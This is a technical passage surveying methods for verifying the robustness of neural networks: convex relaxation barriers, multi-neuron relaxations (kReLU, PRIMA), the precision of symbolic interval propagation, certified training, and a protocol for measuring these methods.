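In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied how much this limit matters in trained networks. They considered every method that treats affine layers exactly and replaces each activation function separately with a convex region. The tightest such method uses the triangle for every unstable ReLU and computes each bound on each neuron by solving a linear program (LP), which optimises a linear expression under linear constraints. They called its result a barrier because no method of this kind can give a tighter one. The barrier applies to DeepZ, Neurify, CROWN and DeepPoly. It also applies to SymBox, because the rectangle SymBox uses for an unstable ReLU contains the triangle. They also proved that a family of methods based on the dual optimisation problem has the same limit.

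They then computed the barrier for a range of networks, using more than 22 CPU-years. The table gives some of their results for handwritten-digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each number is a percentage of test images. The true robust error is the share of images that the network misclassifies, either as they are or after a permitted perturbation. An attack gives a lower bound on it, and a verifier gives an upper bound by counting the images it cannot prove robust.

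| Training and perturbation limit | Attack | Exact solver, one-hour limit | Tightest single-neuron LP | Fast single-neuron method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.37 | 20.43 to 48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| On adversarial examples, 0.1 | 15.86 | 16.25 to 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| To make a relaxation tight, 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |

On the network trained on adversarial examples, at least 27% of the images are robust but cannot be verified by any single-neuron method. Better slopes could recover at most the 10 points between the last two columns. On the network trained to make a relaxation tight, the LP is within 3 points of the exact answer. The barrier therefore matters much more for some networks than for others, and Salman and colleagues say it need not be a problem when training can produce networks that suit the relaxation.

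### An inequality between two outputs

In the example, h₁ + h₂ = 2·x₁ and h₁ − h₂ = 2·x₂ both lie in [−2, 2], so the pair (h₁, h₂) stays in the diamond |h₁| + |h₂| ≤ 2. The triangle relaxation treats each ReLU separately over its own interval, and the two intervals form a square with twice the diamond's area.

Since ReLU(v) = (v + |v|)/2, the diamond gives

r₁ + r₂ = (h₁ + h₂)/2 + (|h₁| + |h₂|)/2 ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2

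The inequality r₁ + r₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 is enough to prove the exact bound.

A verifier with a symbolic map can find such an inequality for any two unstable ReLUs in a layer. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the slopes of their upper lines, and consider

(r₁ − λ₁·h₁) + (r₂ − λ₂·h₂)

Fixing each ReLU as active or inactive makes this expression affine. The verifier substitutes from the map, computes the maximum for each of the four combinations, and takes the largest as the bound d. In the example, both slopes are 0.5, the four expressions are x₁, x₂, −x₂ and −x₁, and d = 1, which gives the inequality above. Adding the two triangle bounds would give d = 2, and in general d is never larger than their sum.

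The sign rule for reading off bounds cannot use an inequality like this directly, but a multiplier can bring it in. For any Λ ≥ 0,

r₁ + r₂ ≤ r₁ + r₂ + Λ·(x₁ + 1 − r₁ − r₂)

because the bracket is never negative. At Λ = 0, the sign rule gives 4. At Λ = 1, r₁ and r₂ cancel and it gives 2. The multipliers for a constrained zonotope work in the same way, except that they may be negative because they apply to equations.

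### Star sets

Like a zonotope, a star set represents each neuron as a constant plus a weighted sum of variables, but it can also store any linear inequalities between those variables. It is in effect a symbolic map with constraints on the free symbols.

An affine layer changes only the expressions. At an unstable ReLU with input h, the usual rule adds a variable s for the output and the three sides of the triangle relaxation as constraints. The star set keeps both lower sides, whereas DeepPoly keeps only one. Keeping both means that each bound requires solving an LP instead of making a pass over the coefficients.

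For r₁ + r₂, a star set built with this rule still gives an upper bound of 3, because each constraint the rule adds involves only one ReLU. If the verifier also adds s₁ + s₂ ≤ x₁ + 1, the LP lowers the bound to 2. A star set can thus store joint relations, but the verifier needs another method to find them.

With star sets, the verifier can also avoid relaxation by splitting the set at each unstable ReLU into a part with h ≥ 0 and a part with h ≤ 0. Both parts are again star sets. The example needs four star sets, and their largest bound is 2. With n unstable neurons, there can be 2ⁿ star sets.

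### kReLU and PRIMA

*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) introduced kReLU, which approximates up to k ReLUs of a layer jointly. For each group, kReLU encloses the possible inputs in a simple polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. It then computes the convex hull of all input-output pairs, the smallest convex region that contains them. The hull has 2k dimensions, one for each input and output. The verifier collects the inequalities from all groups in one LP.

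For the two ReLUs in the example, the hull has five corners, one from the centre of the diamond and one from each of its four corners. Its five sides are r₁ ≥ 0, r₁ ≥ h₁, r₂ ≥ 0, r₂ ≥ h₂ and the joint inequality. These five inequalities imply the upper sides of the two triangles, so those are no longer needed.

The joint hull is useful only if the polytope relates the inputs to one another. If the verifier supplied only the intervals for h₁ and h₂, the polytope would be the square, the joint hull would be the product of the two triangles, and the bound would stay at 3. The substitution h₁ + h₂ = 2·x₁ makes the improvement possible.

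*A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) reports that, with groups of three neurons, kReLU's region had a volume seven orders of magnitude smaller than DeepPoly's in one case and nine in another. The number of regions proved robust rose far less, for example from 316 with a verifier that relaxes neurons separately to 506 with kReLU on one network.

kReLU computes each hull exactly, which limits the number and size of the groups. With four ReLUs, a single hull takes several minutes. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, replace this step with an approximation that takes less than 50 milliseconds. Their method has four steps.

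1. **Choose the groups.** PRIMA leaves out stable neurons, whose equations are already exact. It divides the rest of a layer into sets, usually of 50 or 100 neurons, and picks groups of three within each set so that any two groups share at most a fixed number of neurons. A set of 100 neurons contains 161,700 possible groups of three. If two groups may share only one neuron, at most 1,650 can be chosen.
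2. **Enclose the inputs.** For each group, PRIMA bounds every sum of the inputs with coefficients −1, 0 or 1, using DeepPoly or a similar verifier. This gives 3ᵏ − 1 constraints, or 26 for three neurons. For h₁ and h₂, these constraints describe the diamond exactly.
3. **Split and lift.** PRIMA cuts the polytope where each input is zero, so that every ReLU is linear on each piece. It then adds the outputs one at a time and joins the pieces in pairs.
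4. **Combine.** All the resulting inequalities go into an LP for the whole network.

In the example, the third step adds r₂ first. The joined pieces satisfy 2·r₂ ≤ 2 − h₁ + h₂ where h₁ ≥ 0, and 2·r₂ ≤ 2 + h₁ + h₂ where h₁ ≤ 0. PRIMA then sets r₁ = h₁ where h₁ ≥ 0 and r₁ = 0 where h₁ ≤ 0. Both inequalities become the joint inequality 2·r₁ + 2·r₂ ≤ 2 + h₁ + h₂, so the final join keeps it.

Adding the outputs one at a time keeps the dimension of each join low. PRIMA's approximate join is exact in up to three dimensions. In higher dimensions it may return a region larger than the hull, but that region always contains the hull, so the result stays sound. Its running time is polynomial in the number of constraints and corners, while exact methods take time exponential in the dimension.

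Müller and colleagues compared PRIMA with kReLU on the first 1,000 test images for each network. The table shows how many images each method proved robust and its average time per image in seconds.

| Network | kReLU | PRIMA | Upper limit on robust images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 layers of 100, ordinary training | 441 (307 s) | 510 (159 s) | 842 |
| Digits, 8 layers of 200, ordinary training | 506 (464 s) | 624 (395 s) | 911 |
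| Digits, large convolutional, trained for provability | 736 (40 s) | 775 (11 s) | 804 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, large convolutional, adversarial training | 459 (346 s) | 483 (176 s) | 613 |

PRIMA proved more in every row and took less time, but it left around 300 images undecided on the two normally trained networks. On the first network, DeepPoly proves about 16% of the images and PRIMA proves 51%. Joint inequalities account for only part of that difference, because on fully connected networks PRIMA also tightens individual neuron bounds with LPs and an exact encoding of the second layer. Müller and colleagues found that many groups of three neurons worked better than fewer, larger groups.

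### Relating one output to several inputs

A verifier can also prove an upper bound below 3 without starting from an inequality between r₁ and r₂. Since x₁ ≤ 1, r₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) is at most 1 + x₂, and r₂ is likewise at most 1 − x₂. Adding these gives r₁ + r₂ ≤ 2. Each of the two inequalities bounds the output of a single ReLU using x₂ alone instead of the sum h₁ or h₂.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues (2020) use inequalities of this kind in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*. They get past the barrier without grouping neurons by relaxing the ReLU together with the affine layer before it. This works because the barrier applies only to relaxations that treat each ReLU's input as a single number.

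This approach can tighten bounds that kReLU cannot. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give the example max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with both inputs in [0, 1]. Only one neuron is unstable, so kReLU has no other unstable neuron to group it with and gives the same upper bound as the triangle relaxation, 1.5. But the ReLU's output is at most 1 − x₂, and adding x₂ gives the exact bound of 1. To find this inequality, the relaxation has to consider the unstable ReLU together with the stable neuron that carries x₂.

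### Relaxing only a few neurons jointly

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) computes joint inequalities for only two or three neurons at a time. The method starts from DeepPoly's bounds and scores each unstable neuron by estimating how much fixing its sign would narrow the output bounds. It then picks the best-scoring neurons from one layer.

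For these neurons, the method bounds sums such as (r₁ − λ₁·h₁) + (r₂ − λ₂·h₂), with every combination of signs. There are 4 combinations for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, so Shmuel and Katz stop at three. To bound each sum, the method fixes each neuron as active or inactive, optimises a bound for each case, and keeps the weakest bound. The same calculation gave d = 1 in the example, except that Shmuel and Katz optimise over relaxations of the whole network instead of substituting exact expressions. The method then solves LPs with the new inequalities to tighten the bounds on all neurons, and repeats the cycle up to ten times.

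They added the method to Marabou, a complete verifier, and used it only before the search began. They tested it on 344 robustness questions about digit classifiers, most of which used LeakyReLU, a variant of ReLU with a small positive slope for negative inputs.

| Networks | Questions | DeepPoly only | A few neurons jointly | Nearly all neurons jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise linear activations | 272 | 174 | 245 | 40 |
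| Other activations | 72 | 28 | 56 | 54 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

The partial method solved 49% more questions than DeepPoly alone, but 65 of the 99 additional questions it solved involved one network with eight layers of 100 neurons. Marabou was faster without the partial method on easy questions. The last column shows Shmuel and Katz's own variant, which groups consecutive unstable neurons in every layer. Most of its failures were timeouts. Shmuel and Katz did not compare their method with kReLU or PRIMA, so the results do not show that it is better than either.

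### What the expressiveness theorems prove

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader et al., 2023) examines which functions can be written as a ReLU network that a given relaxation bounds exactly. For the triangle and DeepPoly relaxations, such a network exists for every convex piecewise linear function of one variable, but this is not true for Box. For multi-neuron relaxations, a single-layer network is enough for every continuous piecewise linear function of one variable. With two variables, single-neuron relaxations cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes max(x₁, x₂).

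This impossibility must concern exact bounds on every box of inputs, because exact bounds on one fixed box are easy to get. On the unit square, Box gives f = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) the range [0, 2]. Since f never exceeds 1 there, replacing the output with 1 − ReLU(1 − f) doesn't change its values on the square, but Box now gives the exact range [0, 1]. On the smaller square [0, 0.5]², Box still gives the new network an upper bound of 1, which is twice the true maximum.

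Mao and colleagues prove that joint relaxations have a limit too. The tightest relaxation that works one layer at a time takes the convex hull over all neurons of the layer together. In their example, two ReLU outputs u₁ and u₂ can reach (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the midpoint (1, 1). The remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose true minimum is 1. Any convex region that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains (1, 1), where the expression is 0, so no such relaxation can prove a lower bound above 0.

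Scaling the output weights makes this error as large as desired. Relaxing several layers together doesn't remove the limit unless the relaxation covers the whole network. For any fixed fraction of the layers less than the whole, Mao and colleagues construct a network on which the relaxation fails. They separate the two halves of the example by inserting layers that copy their input.

They also prove that, for any network and any fixed input region, there is an equivalent network that the tightest layerwise relaxation bounds exactly. They present this as an advantage over single-neuron relaxations, but their proof clips the output at its true minimum and maximum, which makes Box exact too. The max function is better evidence of an advantage. It can be written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and a relaxation that relates the unstable ReLU to all the layer's inputs bounds this expression exactly on every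 box. No single-neuron relaxation can bound any network computing the max function exactly on every box.

These theorems don't determine how tight a relaxation will be on a particular trained network. The negative results fix a relaxation and then construct a network on which it fails. By contrast, single-neuron relaxations alone gave nearly exact bounds on the network trained for tightness in Salman and colleagues' experiment. The positive results show only that a suitable network exists, and training may produce a different network for the same function. A robustness proof also doesn't need exact bounds. For the margin 2.5 − r₁ − r₂, any upper bound on r₁ + r₂ below 2.5 is enough.

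## Where the precision gain is largest and how to measure it

SymBox gives tighter bounds than Box only where positive and negative weights cancel. For layers whose ReLUs are all stable, a short formula gives the exact gain.

### How much cancels

Let r list the radii of the inputs, where a radius is half the width of an interval, and let |W| contain the absolute values of the entries of W. When a box with radii r passes through an affine layer Wx + b, the resulting neurons have radii |W|·r. Box applies this rule at every layer. Substitution multiplies the weight matrices first and applies the rule once. After k layers with only active ReLUs, the radii are

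- Box: |Wₖ|···|W₁|·r
- substitution: |Wₖ···W₁|·r

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves both formulas for networks without activation functions. Active ReLUs leave the formulas unchanged, and an inactive ReLU sets its neuron's row to zero in both. The Box formula also assumes that Box can prove that the active ReLUs are active. Where it can't, it cuts the interval off at zero, so the result is somewhat narrower than the formula gives.

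Each entry of Wₖ···W₁ is a sum over all paths from one input to one neuron, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it. Substitution adds these contributions with their signs and takes the absolute value at the end. Box takes the absolute values first, so positive and negative paths can't cancel.

In the three-neuron network from the first section, the two paths from x₁ to z contribute 1 and 1, and the two paths from x₂ contribute 1 and −1. Substitution gives x₁ and x₂ weights of 2 and 0, while Box gives them 2 and 2, so Box's interval for z was twice as wide as the true one.

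If no weight is negative, the two formulas agree and the gain is zero. The repeated sum-and-difference layers from the first section, with the matrix W = [[1, 1], [1, −1]], are at the other extreme. W² is twice the identity matrix, but every entry of |W|² is 2. If the input radii are equal, Box intervals are therefore 2^(k/2) times too wide after an even number of layers k, which gives the factor of 32 at ten layers. The same holds with ReLUs if the biases are large enough to keep every Box interval above zero.

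Random weights fall between these cases. Suppose the weights are independent and normally distributed around zero, and each layer has d neurons. An input then reaches each neuron two layers later along d paths. The sum of the paths' absolute contributions grows in proportion to d, but their signed sum grows only like √d. For large d, Box is therefore about √(2d/π) times too wide (8 times for d = 100), and each further layer multiplies this ratio by about the same factor.

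Mao and colleagues define propagation tightness as the width of the exact interval divided by the width of Box's interval, so a tightness of 1 means that Box is exact. They prove that in an untrained network without activation functions, tightness falls polynomially with the number of neurons per layer and exponentially with the number of layers. The ten-layer example has a tightness of 1/32.

Unstable ReLUs limit the precision gain because each one's output becomes a free symbol, and paths that lead into that symbol can no longer cancel against paths that go around it. Larger input regions make more ReLUs unstable, so fewer paths cancel.

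### Margins

The section on recording equalities showed that subtracting the intervals of two scores can make a proof fail where subtracting their expressions succeeds. Only part of this gain requires a symbolic map. Take the example network with x in [4, 6] and y in [3, 4], where a₁ = 2x + 3y lies in [17, 24], a₂ = x − y lies in [0, 3], and both ReLUs are active. Let the correct class have the score o₁ and two rival classes the scores o₂ and o₃:

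- o₁ = a₁ + a₂
- o₂ = a₁ − a₂ − 1
- o₃ = 7·a₂

Subtracting Box's range for o₂, [13, 23], from its range for o₁, [17, 27], gives [−6, 14]. Subtracting the expressions instead gives 2·(x − y) + 1, which has range [1, 7] and proves that the margin is positive.

This proof doesn't need a symbolic map. The last layer and the margin are both affine, so the verifier can merge them and bound o₁ − o₂ = 2·a₂ + 1 directly from the interval for a₂. Box then also gives [1, 7].

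Bounding the margin over o₃ does require the map, because merging only reduces the margin to a₁ − 6·a₂, and Box still treats a₁ and a₂ as unrelated. Substitution gives −4x + 9y, whose lower bound is −24 + 27 = 3.

| Method | o₁ − o₂ | o₁ − o₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Box, subtracting the output ranges | [−6, 14] | [−4, 27] |
| Box, last layer merged with the margin | [1, 7] | [−1, 24] |
| SymBox | [1, 7] | [3, 20] |

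The choice of Box baseline therefore changes the apparent gain. On o₁ − o₂, SymBox's interval is 30% as wide as Box's if the baseline subtracts output ranges, and the same width if the baseline merges the last layer. In published descriptions, interval propagation often bounds the outputs first and the score differences afterwards. Mao and colleagues describe it this way, and so does *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). In an experiment that follows such a description literally, substitution would appear to produce a gain that Box can get by merging the last layer, with almost no extra computation.

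### Li and colleagues' measurements on handwritten digits

Li and colleagues tested their method on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. They report the bound proportion, which is the width of a method's interval for each output neuron divided by the width of Box's interval, averaged over the outputs. A smaller proportion means tighter bounds.

Li and colleagues' tolerances δ are not comparable with the L∞ radii in most other papers. The usual robustness region, an L∞ ball, lets every pixel move by up to δ in both directions. In their region, a pixel can change only if its value is at least 1 − δ, and it can only become brighter, up to the maximum of 1. At δ = 0.1, for example, a pixel of value 0.95 can rise by 0.05. The dark background, which makes up most of a digit image, stays fixed even at δ = 0.6.

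The largest experiment used 1,000 test images, 100 for each digit, on a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons each. It compared SymBox with two general-purpose zonotope libraries, Apron and Elina, and with Planet, a complete verifier that can also report bounds.

| δ | Apron zonotope | Elina zonotope | SymBox | Planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.1% | 7.1% | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| 0.2 | 11.1% | 10.9% | 6.9% | 6.1% |
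| 0.3 | 18.8% | 18.3% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| 0.4 | 30.1% | 29.3% | 10.3% | 7.0% |
| 0.5 | 45.1% | 44.3% | 14.5% | 8.0% |
| 0.6 | 55.7% | 54.9% | 20.0% | 9.0% |

At δ = 0.1, SymBox removes about 94% of Box's width and comes within about 5% of Planet's result. At δ = 0.6, it still removes 80%, but the proportion it leaves is more than twice Planet's. The gain over Box is thus largest for small regions, as the cancellation formula predicts. The gain over the zonotopes, however, is small at δ = 0.1, where the zonotopes also find most ReLUs stable, and largest at δ = 0.5, where their intervals are about three times as wide as SymBox's.

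Planet's figures are a useful reference but may not be the exact ranges, because Planet also uses a linear approximation of the network.

A second experiment tested larger networks on only three images. It included AI2's technique of tracking up to 32 boxes or zonotopes at once. The proportions below are averages over the three images and all six tolerances.

| Hidden layers | 32 boxes | 32 Elina zonotopes | SymBox | Planet |
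|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 neurons | 89.7% | 15.9% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| 6 of 20 | 89.4% | 8.2% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 3 of 50 | 89.4% | 12.4% | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| 3 of 100 | 89.4% | 13.1% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| 6 of 100 | 89.2% | 17.9% | 3.3% | 0.15% |
| 9 of 200 | 88.6% | over one hour | 5.5% | over one hour |

Using 32 boxes instead of one takes around 32 times the time and memory but removes only about a tenth of the width, far less than one symbolic map removes. The gain is probably small because extra boxes reduce the loss at joins, while most of Box's loss comes from the affine layers, where each of the 32 boxes omits the same correlations.

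The effects of depth and width match Mao and colleagues' theory. Increasing the number of 20-neuron hidden layers from three to six lowers SymBox's proportion from 9.7% to 1.8%. With three layers, widening each from 20 to 50 neurons lowers it from 9.7% to 6.9%, and widening each to 100 lowers it to 5.1%.

Unstable neurons limit the precision gain on the larger networks. On the network with six layers of 100 neurons, SymBox's intervals are 30 times narrower than Box's but still about 22 times as wide as Planet's, which are only 0.15% as wide as Box's. Li and colleagues mention this network as an exception to their general finding that SymBox is nearly as precise as Planet.

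### Stable neurons and usable bounds

The preprint of the paper counts how many ReLUs each method proves stable. On the network with nine layers of 200 neurons, Li and colleagues report these counts for one image, out of 1,800:

| δ | Box | Zonotope | SymBox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 469 | 770 | 1,773 |
| 0.4 | 271 | 350 | 741 |
| 0.6 | 177 | 200 | 263 |

All three methods compute exact intervals for the first layer, because it is a single affine map of a box, so they find the same stable ReLUs among its 200. At δ = 0.1, the 1,304 neurons that SymBox proves stable and Box does not must therefore all be in layers two to nine. At δ = 0.6, the difference shrinks to 86. Each unstable ReLU loosens the bounds of later neurons, which makes more of them unstable, so the advantage can collapse over a fairly narrow range of tolerances.

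On the smallest network at δ = 0.1, SymBox proves 59 of the 60 neurons stable and Box proves 57. Yet SymBox's output intervals on that network are on average only 6% as wide as Box's. Two methods can agree about almost every ReLU and still give very different output bounds, because Box discards the expressions of neurons it has proved active.

A small bound proportion doesn't guarantee a useful bound. For another image at δ = 0.6, the preprint gives bounds on the score for the digit 7. On the smallest network, SymBox narrows Box's [−24.6, 17.8] to [−6.8, −0.5], so the score must be negative. On the nine-layer network, it narrows [−206,814, 231,106] to [−70,992, 79,330], which is 34% as wide but still far too wide to prove anything about the classification.

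The results change on a convolutional network with max pooling, where the interval widths for the same image and score are 990 for Box, 468 for SymBox, 373 for the zonotope alone and 160 for SymZono. Zonotopes keep relations through pooling that SymBox loses, as the pooling example in the section on numeric domains showed. For a third image, Box proved robustness at none of the six tolerances, SymBox and the zonotope proved it up to 0.2, and SymZono proved it up to 0.3.

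The running times for that third image depend strongly on network size. On the smallest network, SymBox took 12.9 seconds and Box 11.2. On the nine-layer network, SymBox took 643 seconds and Box 112, so SymBox took almost six times as long. Li and colleagues say in the published paper that adding symbolic propagation takes less than twice the time in most cases. This holds here for small networks and for zonotopes, but not for SymBox on the largest fully connected networks. But SymBox proved robustness up to δ = 0.3 on the nine-layer network, where Box proved nothing.

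### Comparisons with DeepZ and DeepPoly

Li and colleagues mention DeepZ and DeepPoly as related work but did not run them. Their zonotope baselines treat an unstable ReLU more coarsely than DeepZ does, so the experiments show that SymBox beats the older zonotope libraries, but not how it ranks among verifiers built for neural networks.

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) supplies part of the missing comparison. For one convolutional MNIST network with ordinary training, it plots the share of images that each method could prove robust as the L∞ radius grew. The area under each method's curve measures how much that method proves over the whole range of radii. One of the methods, hBox, treats ReLUs as SymBox does.

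Box scored 0.73, hBox 1.76, DeepZ 3.00 and DeepPoly 3.36. SymBox's rule thus more than doubles Box's score, and DeepPoly's rule nearly doubles the score again. Only the order and rough ratios matter here, since the scores change with the network.

A hybrid method uses plain Box for the hidden layers and DeepPoly's rule, with back-substitution, only for the output. It scored 2.15, higher than hBox, even though hBox has tighter hidden-layer bounds. On this network, keeping a sloped line at each unstable ReLU raised the score more than keeping exact expressions through stable ReLUs and constant intervals for unstable ones.

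The two papers about Libra, the fairness tool from earlier sections, use a different task and report more mixed results. Libra divides the input space into pieces and computes bounds on each piece. If the bounds determine the class, the piece is fair. If at most U ReLUs remain unstable, Libra runs an exact but slow backward analysis on the piece. Otherwise it splits the piece again, leaving pieces unanalysed once they reach a minimum size L. Coverage is the share of the input space that Libra analyses, and tighter bounds raise it by proving more ReLUs stable.

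Mazzucato and Urban measured coverage on five small networks that predict income from census data, with L = 0.5 and U = 5. Each figure is an average of five runs.

| Hidden layers | Box | SymBox | DeepPoly | Neurify | Product of the last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 neurons | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.4% | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| 4 of 3 | 69.1% | 76.7% | 66.4% | 64.6% | 77.3% |
| 4 of 5 | 41.0% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 53.1% | 68.2% |
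| 4 of 10 | 0.4% | 34.7% | 38.7% | 41.2% | 51.2% |
| 9 of 5 | 1.7% | 43.8% | 51.2% | 50.6% | 55.5% |

SymBox improves on Box in every row, by less than 2 points on the easiest network and by 42 points on the deepest. It also matches or beats DeepPoly and Neurify on the three smallest networks. On the network with four layers of three neurons, both cover less than Box. According to Mazzucato and Urban, this is probably because DeepPoly and Neurify can give a ReLU's output a negative lower bound.

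The earlier paper, *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019), tests larger networks and varies the size of the queried region, with a limit of 13 hours per run. Coverage here is the share of that region that Libra could analyse.

| Hidden neurons | Queried share of the input space | Box | SymBox | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100% | 0.05% | 61.4% | 43.7% |
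| 80 | 0.009% | 99.93% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 320 | 100% | 0% | 24.3% | 0.02% |
| 320 | 0.009% | 99.93% | 99.94% | 99.93% |

On the smallest region, all three domains succeed almost everywhere, so tighter bounds can add few proofs. On the whole input space, Box fails almost completely, but SymBox does not. The MNIST experiment measures how much substitution narrows intervals relative to Box, and that gain is largest for small regions. This experiment measures how many more proofs succeed, and that gain is largest for regions where Box has started to fail and substitution still works.

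SymBox is not always worth its running time. On a network with 1,280 hidden neurons and a query covering 1% of the input space, it raised coverage from 97.9% to 98.7% but took 3 hours 32 minutes, compared with about an hour for Box. The best domain also depends on the network and the data. On a Japanese credit dataset with L = 0.5 and U = 4, DeepPoly covered 69.8%, SymBox 58.3% and Box 15.3%.

Comparing the two papers shows how much an implementation can matter. For the network with nine layers of five neurons, Urban and colleagues report that DeepPoly covers 36.6% with U = 4 and 38.1% with U = 6, behind SymBox's 42.0% and 45.0%. Mazzucato and Urban, with U = 5, report 51.2% for DeepPoly and 43.8% for SymBox. SymBox's result lies between its two earlier ones, but DeepPoly's is 13 points above the higher of its own, which puts it ahead of SymBox. How Libra chooses its splits also changed between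 the papers, but a change in the DeepPoly code is the more likely cause, because the other domains' results hardly changed.

### Networks trained with interval bounds

Substitution improves precision least on networks whose training has already made Box tight. Certified training computes a bound on the worst-case loss over a region around each training image and adjusts the weights to reduce that bound. Certified training that computes the bound with Box is called interval bound propagation (IBP).

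Since Box's radii depend on the absolute values of the weights, IBP training penalises every path, including paths that would cancel. Training can lower this penalty by shrinking the weights or by arranging their signs so that little cancels. Mao and colleagues found that IBP training raises tightness almost to 1, while training methods that don't use IBP barely raise it.

Mao and colleagues also show that, in a network of two affine layers, Box is exact for every input box only if the nonzero contributions of all paths from any given input to any given output have the same sign. For example, suppose the first layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next neuron is a·y₁ + b·y₂. The paths from x₁ contribute a and b, and those from x₂ contribute a and −b. Both pairs can meet the condition only if a or b is zero, so the neuron has to ignore y₁ or y₂. When no weights are zero and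 the combined matrix is d × d with no zero entries, they show that only 2d − 1 of its d² signs can be chosen freely, which is 199 out of 10,000 for d = 100.

The restriction helps explain why IBP-trained networks are easy to verify but less accurate on ordinary images. It also limits how much precision any verifier can gain over Box on them. A sound method's intervals contain the exact range, so its bound proportion can't be smaller than the tightness. If the tightness is 0.9, even a perfect method can remove only 10% of Box's width.

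In practice, training with a tighter method gives worse results, even though the network could then keep weights that cancel. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network with each method and measured the share of images they could prove robust at an L∞ radius of 0.3. The share was 86.8% with Box, 83.7% with hBox, 70.2% with DeepPoly and 69.8% with DeepZ, which is nearly the reverse of the methods' order on the network with ordinary training.

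Jovanović and colleagues attribute the reversal to the losses that gradient-based training has to minimize, not to tightness itself. With some methods, the loss jumps when the weights change slightly, and with others it depends on the weights in a very nonlinear way. Jovanović and colleagues also prove that if training could find the best possible weights, a method that is always tighter than another would certify at least as many images.

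The example network shows such a jump for SymBox. For the same inputs as in the margin example, h₂ lies in [0, 3] and SymBox gives the output a₁ − a₂ the range [16, 22]. Lowering the bias of h₂ by 0.01 changes its range to [−0.01, 2.99], so SymBox replaces the expression with a free symbol and the output range widens to [14.01, 24]. The true range moves by only 0.01, and so does Box's lower bound, from 14 to 14.01. A gradient computed just before the jump does not reflect it, so a training update can easily cross that point.

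*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) proposes smoothing the loss to remove such jumps, so that tighter bounds can be used in training. But Box, also called IBP, remains the standard choice. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods.

Most of these methods no longer use Box on the full region. Some propagate a smaller box inside it, and others mix the Box loss with a loss on adversarial examples. Mao and colleagues found that such methods raise tightness less than full IBP training does but give better overall performance. A tighter verifier can therefore gain more on the resulting networks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes the usual practice of training with Box and then using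 tighter bounds inside complete verifiers, which split the problem into cases.

### A measuring protocol

A useful test of symbolic propagation needs at least two networks, one trained normally and one trained with IBP, because the expected gain differs so much between them. A deeper version of the normally trained network shows whether the gain grows with depth or falls sharply as neurons become unstable. The input regions should be L∞ balls at several radii, clipped to valid pixel values, which keeps each region a box. Box, SymBox, DeepZ and DeepPoly should run on the same images, preferably with shared code for everything except the abstract domain. Box should merge the last layer with each margin, as the other methods do.

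The first measure is the width of the margin's interval divided by the width of Box's interval, which requires recording both ends for every image and rival class. The median ratio should be reported separately for each radius, because pooling can hide large differences. Li and colleagues' average over six tolerances on the smallest network is 11.0%, but the values range from 6.2% to 20.0%. The lower end of the margin should also have its own column, because a proof depends only on whether it is positive.

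Comparison with Box shows how much precision a method has gained. Measuring how much more it could gain requires the true range of the margin, or a bound on it. On small networks, an exact solver can compute the true range. On large ones, the program can run the network on many inputs from the region, including those found by attacks, and record the lowest and highest margins. The true interval is at least this wide, so if SymBox's interval is only slightly wider, no other method can improve on it much.

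Counting the stable neurons in each layer shows where the methods begin to differ. The methods should all agree on the first layer, so a difference there points to a bug. It helps to count active and inactive neurons separately, because an inactive neuron removes its paths from every method's calculation, while an active one passes on an expression that SymBox can use but Box cannot.

The certified share is measured by counting the correctly classified images on which every margin is provably positive, and an attack gives an upper bound on how many images could be robust. The most informative radii are those at which Box fails to prove many images that the attack also fails to break. Jovanović and colleagues show that SymBox's rule is always at least as tight as Box's, so SymBox should prove every image that Box proves, and an exception again means a bug. Neither DeepPoly nor SymBox is always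 at least as tight as the other, so the table should also give the number of images that only one of the two could prove, which indicates how much a reduced product might add.

Timing comparisons should cover the whole task on the same hardware, from reading the input region to the final answer. SymBox is usually slower than Box for a single pass through the network, but it can be faster overall if the verifier splits the problem when the bounds are inconclusive. On four processors, Mazzucato and Urban's analysis of the entire input space of a 20-neuron network took 19 hours 20 minutes with Box but 7 hours 39 minutes with SymBox, because the tighter bounds left fewer pieces to split and analyse.

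## Using the tighter bounds in a complete verifier

If the output bounds are too loose to prove a property, symbolic propagation gives no answer. A complete verifier instead divides the problem into cases until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. This can take hours even on a small network, and tighter bounds can reduce the time considerably.

### How bounds save work

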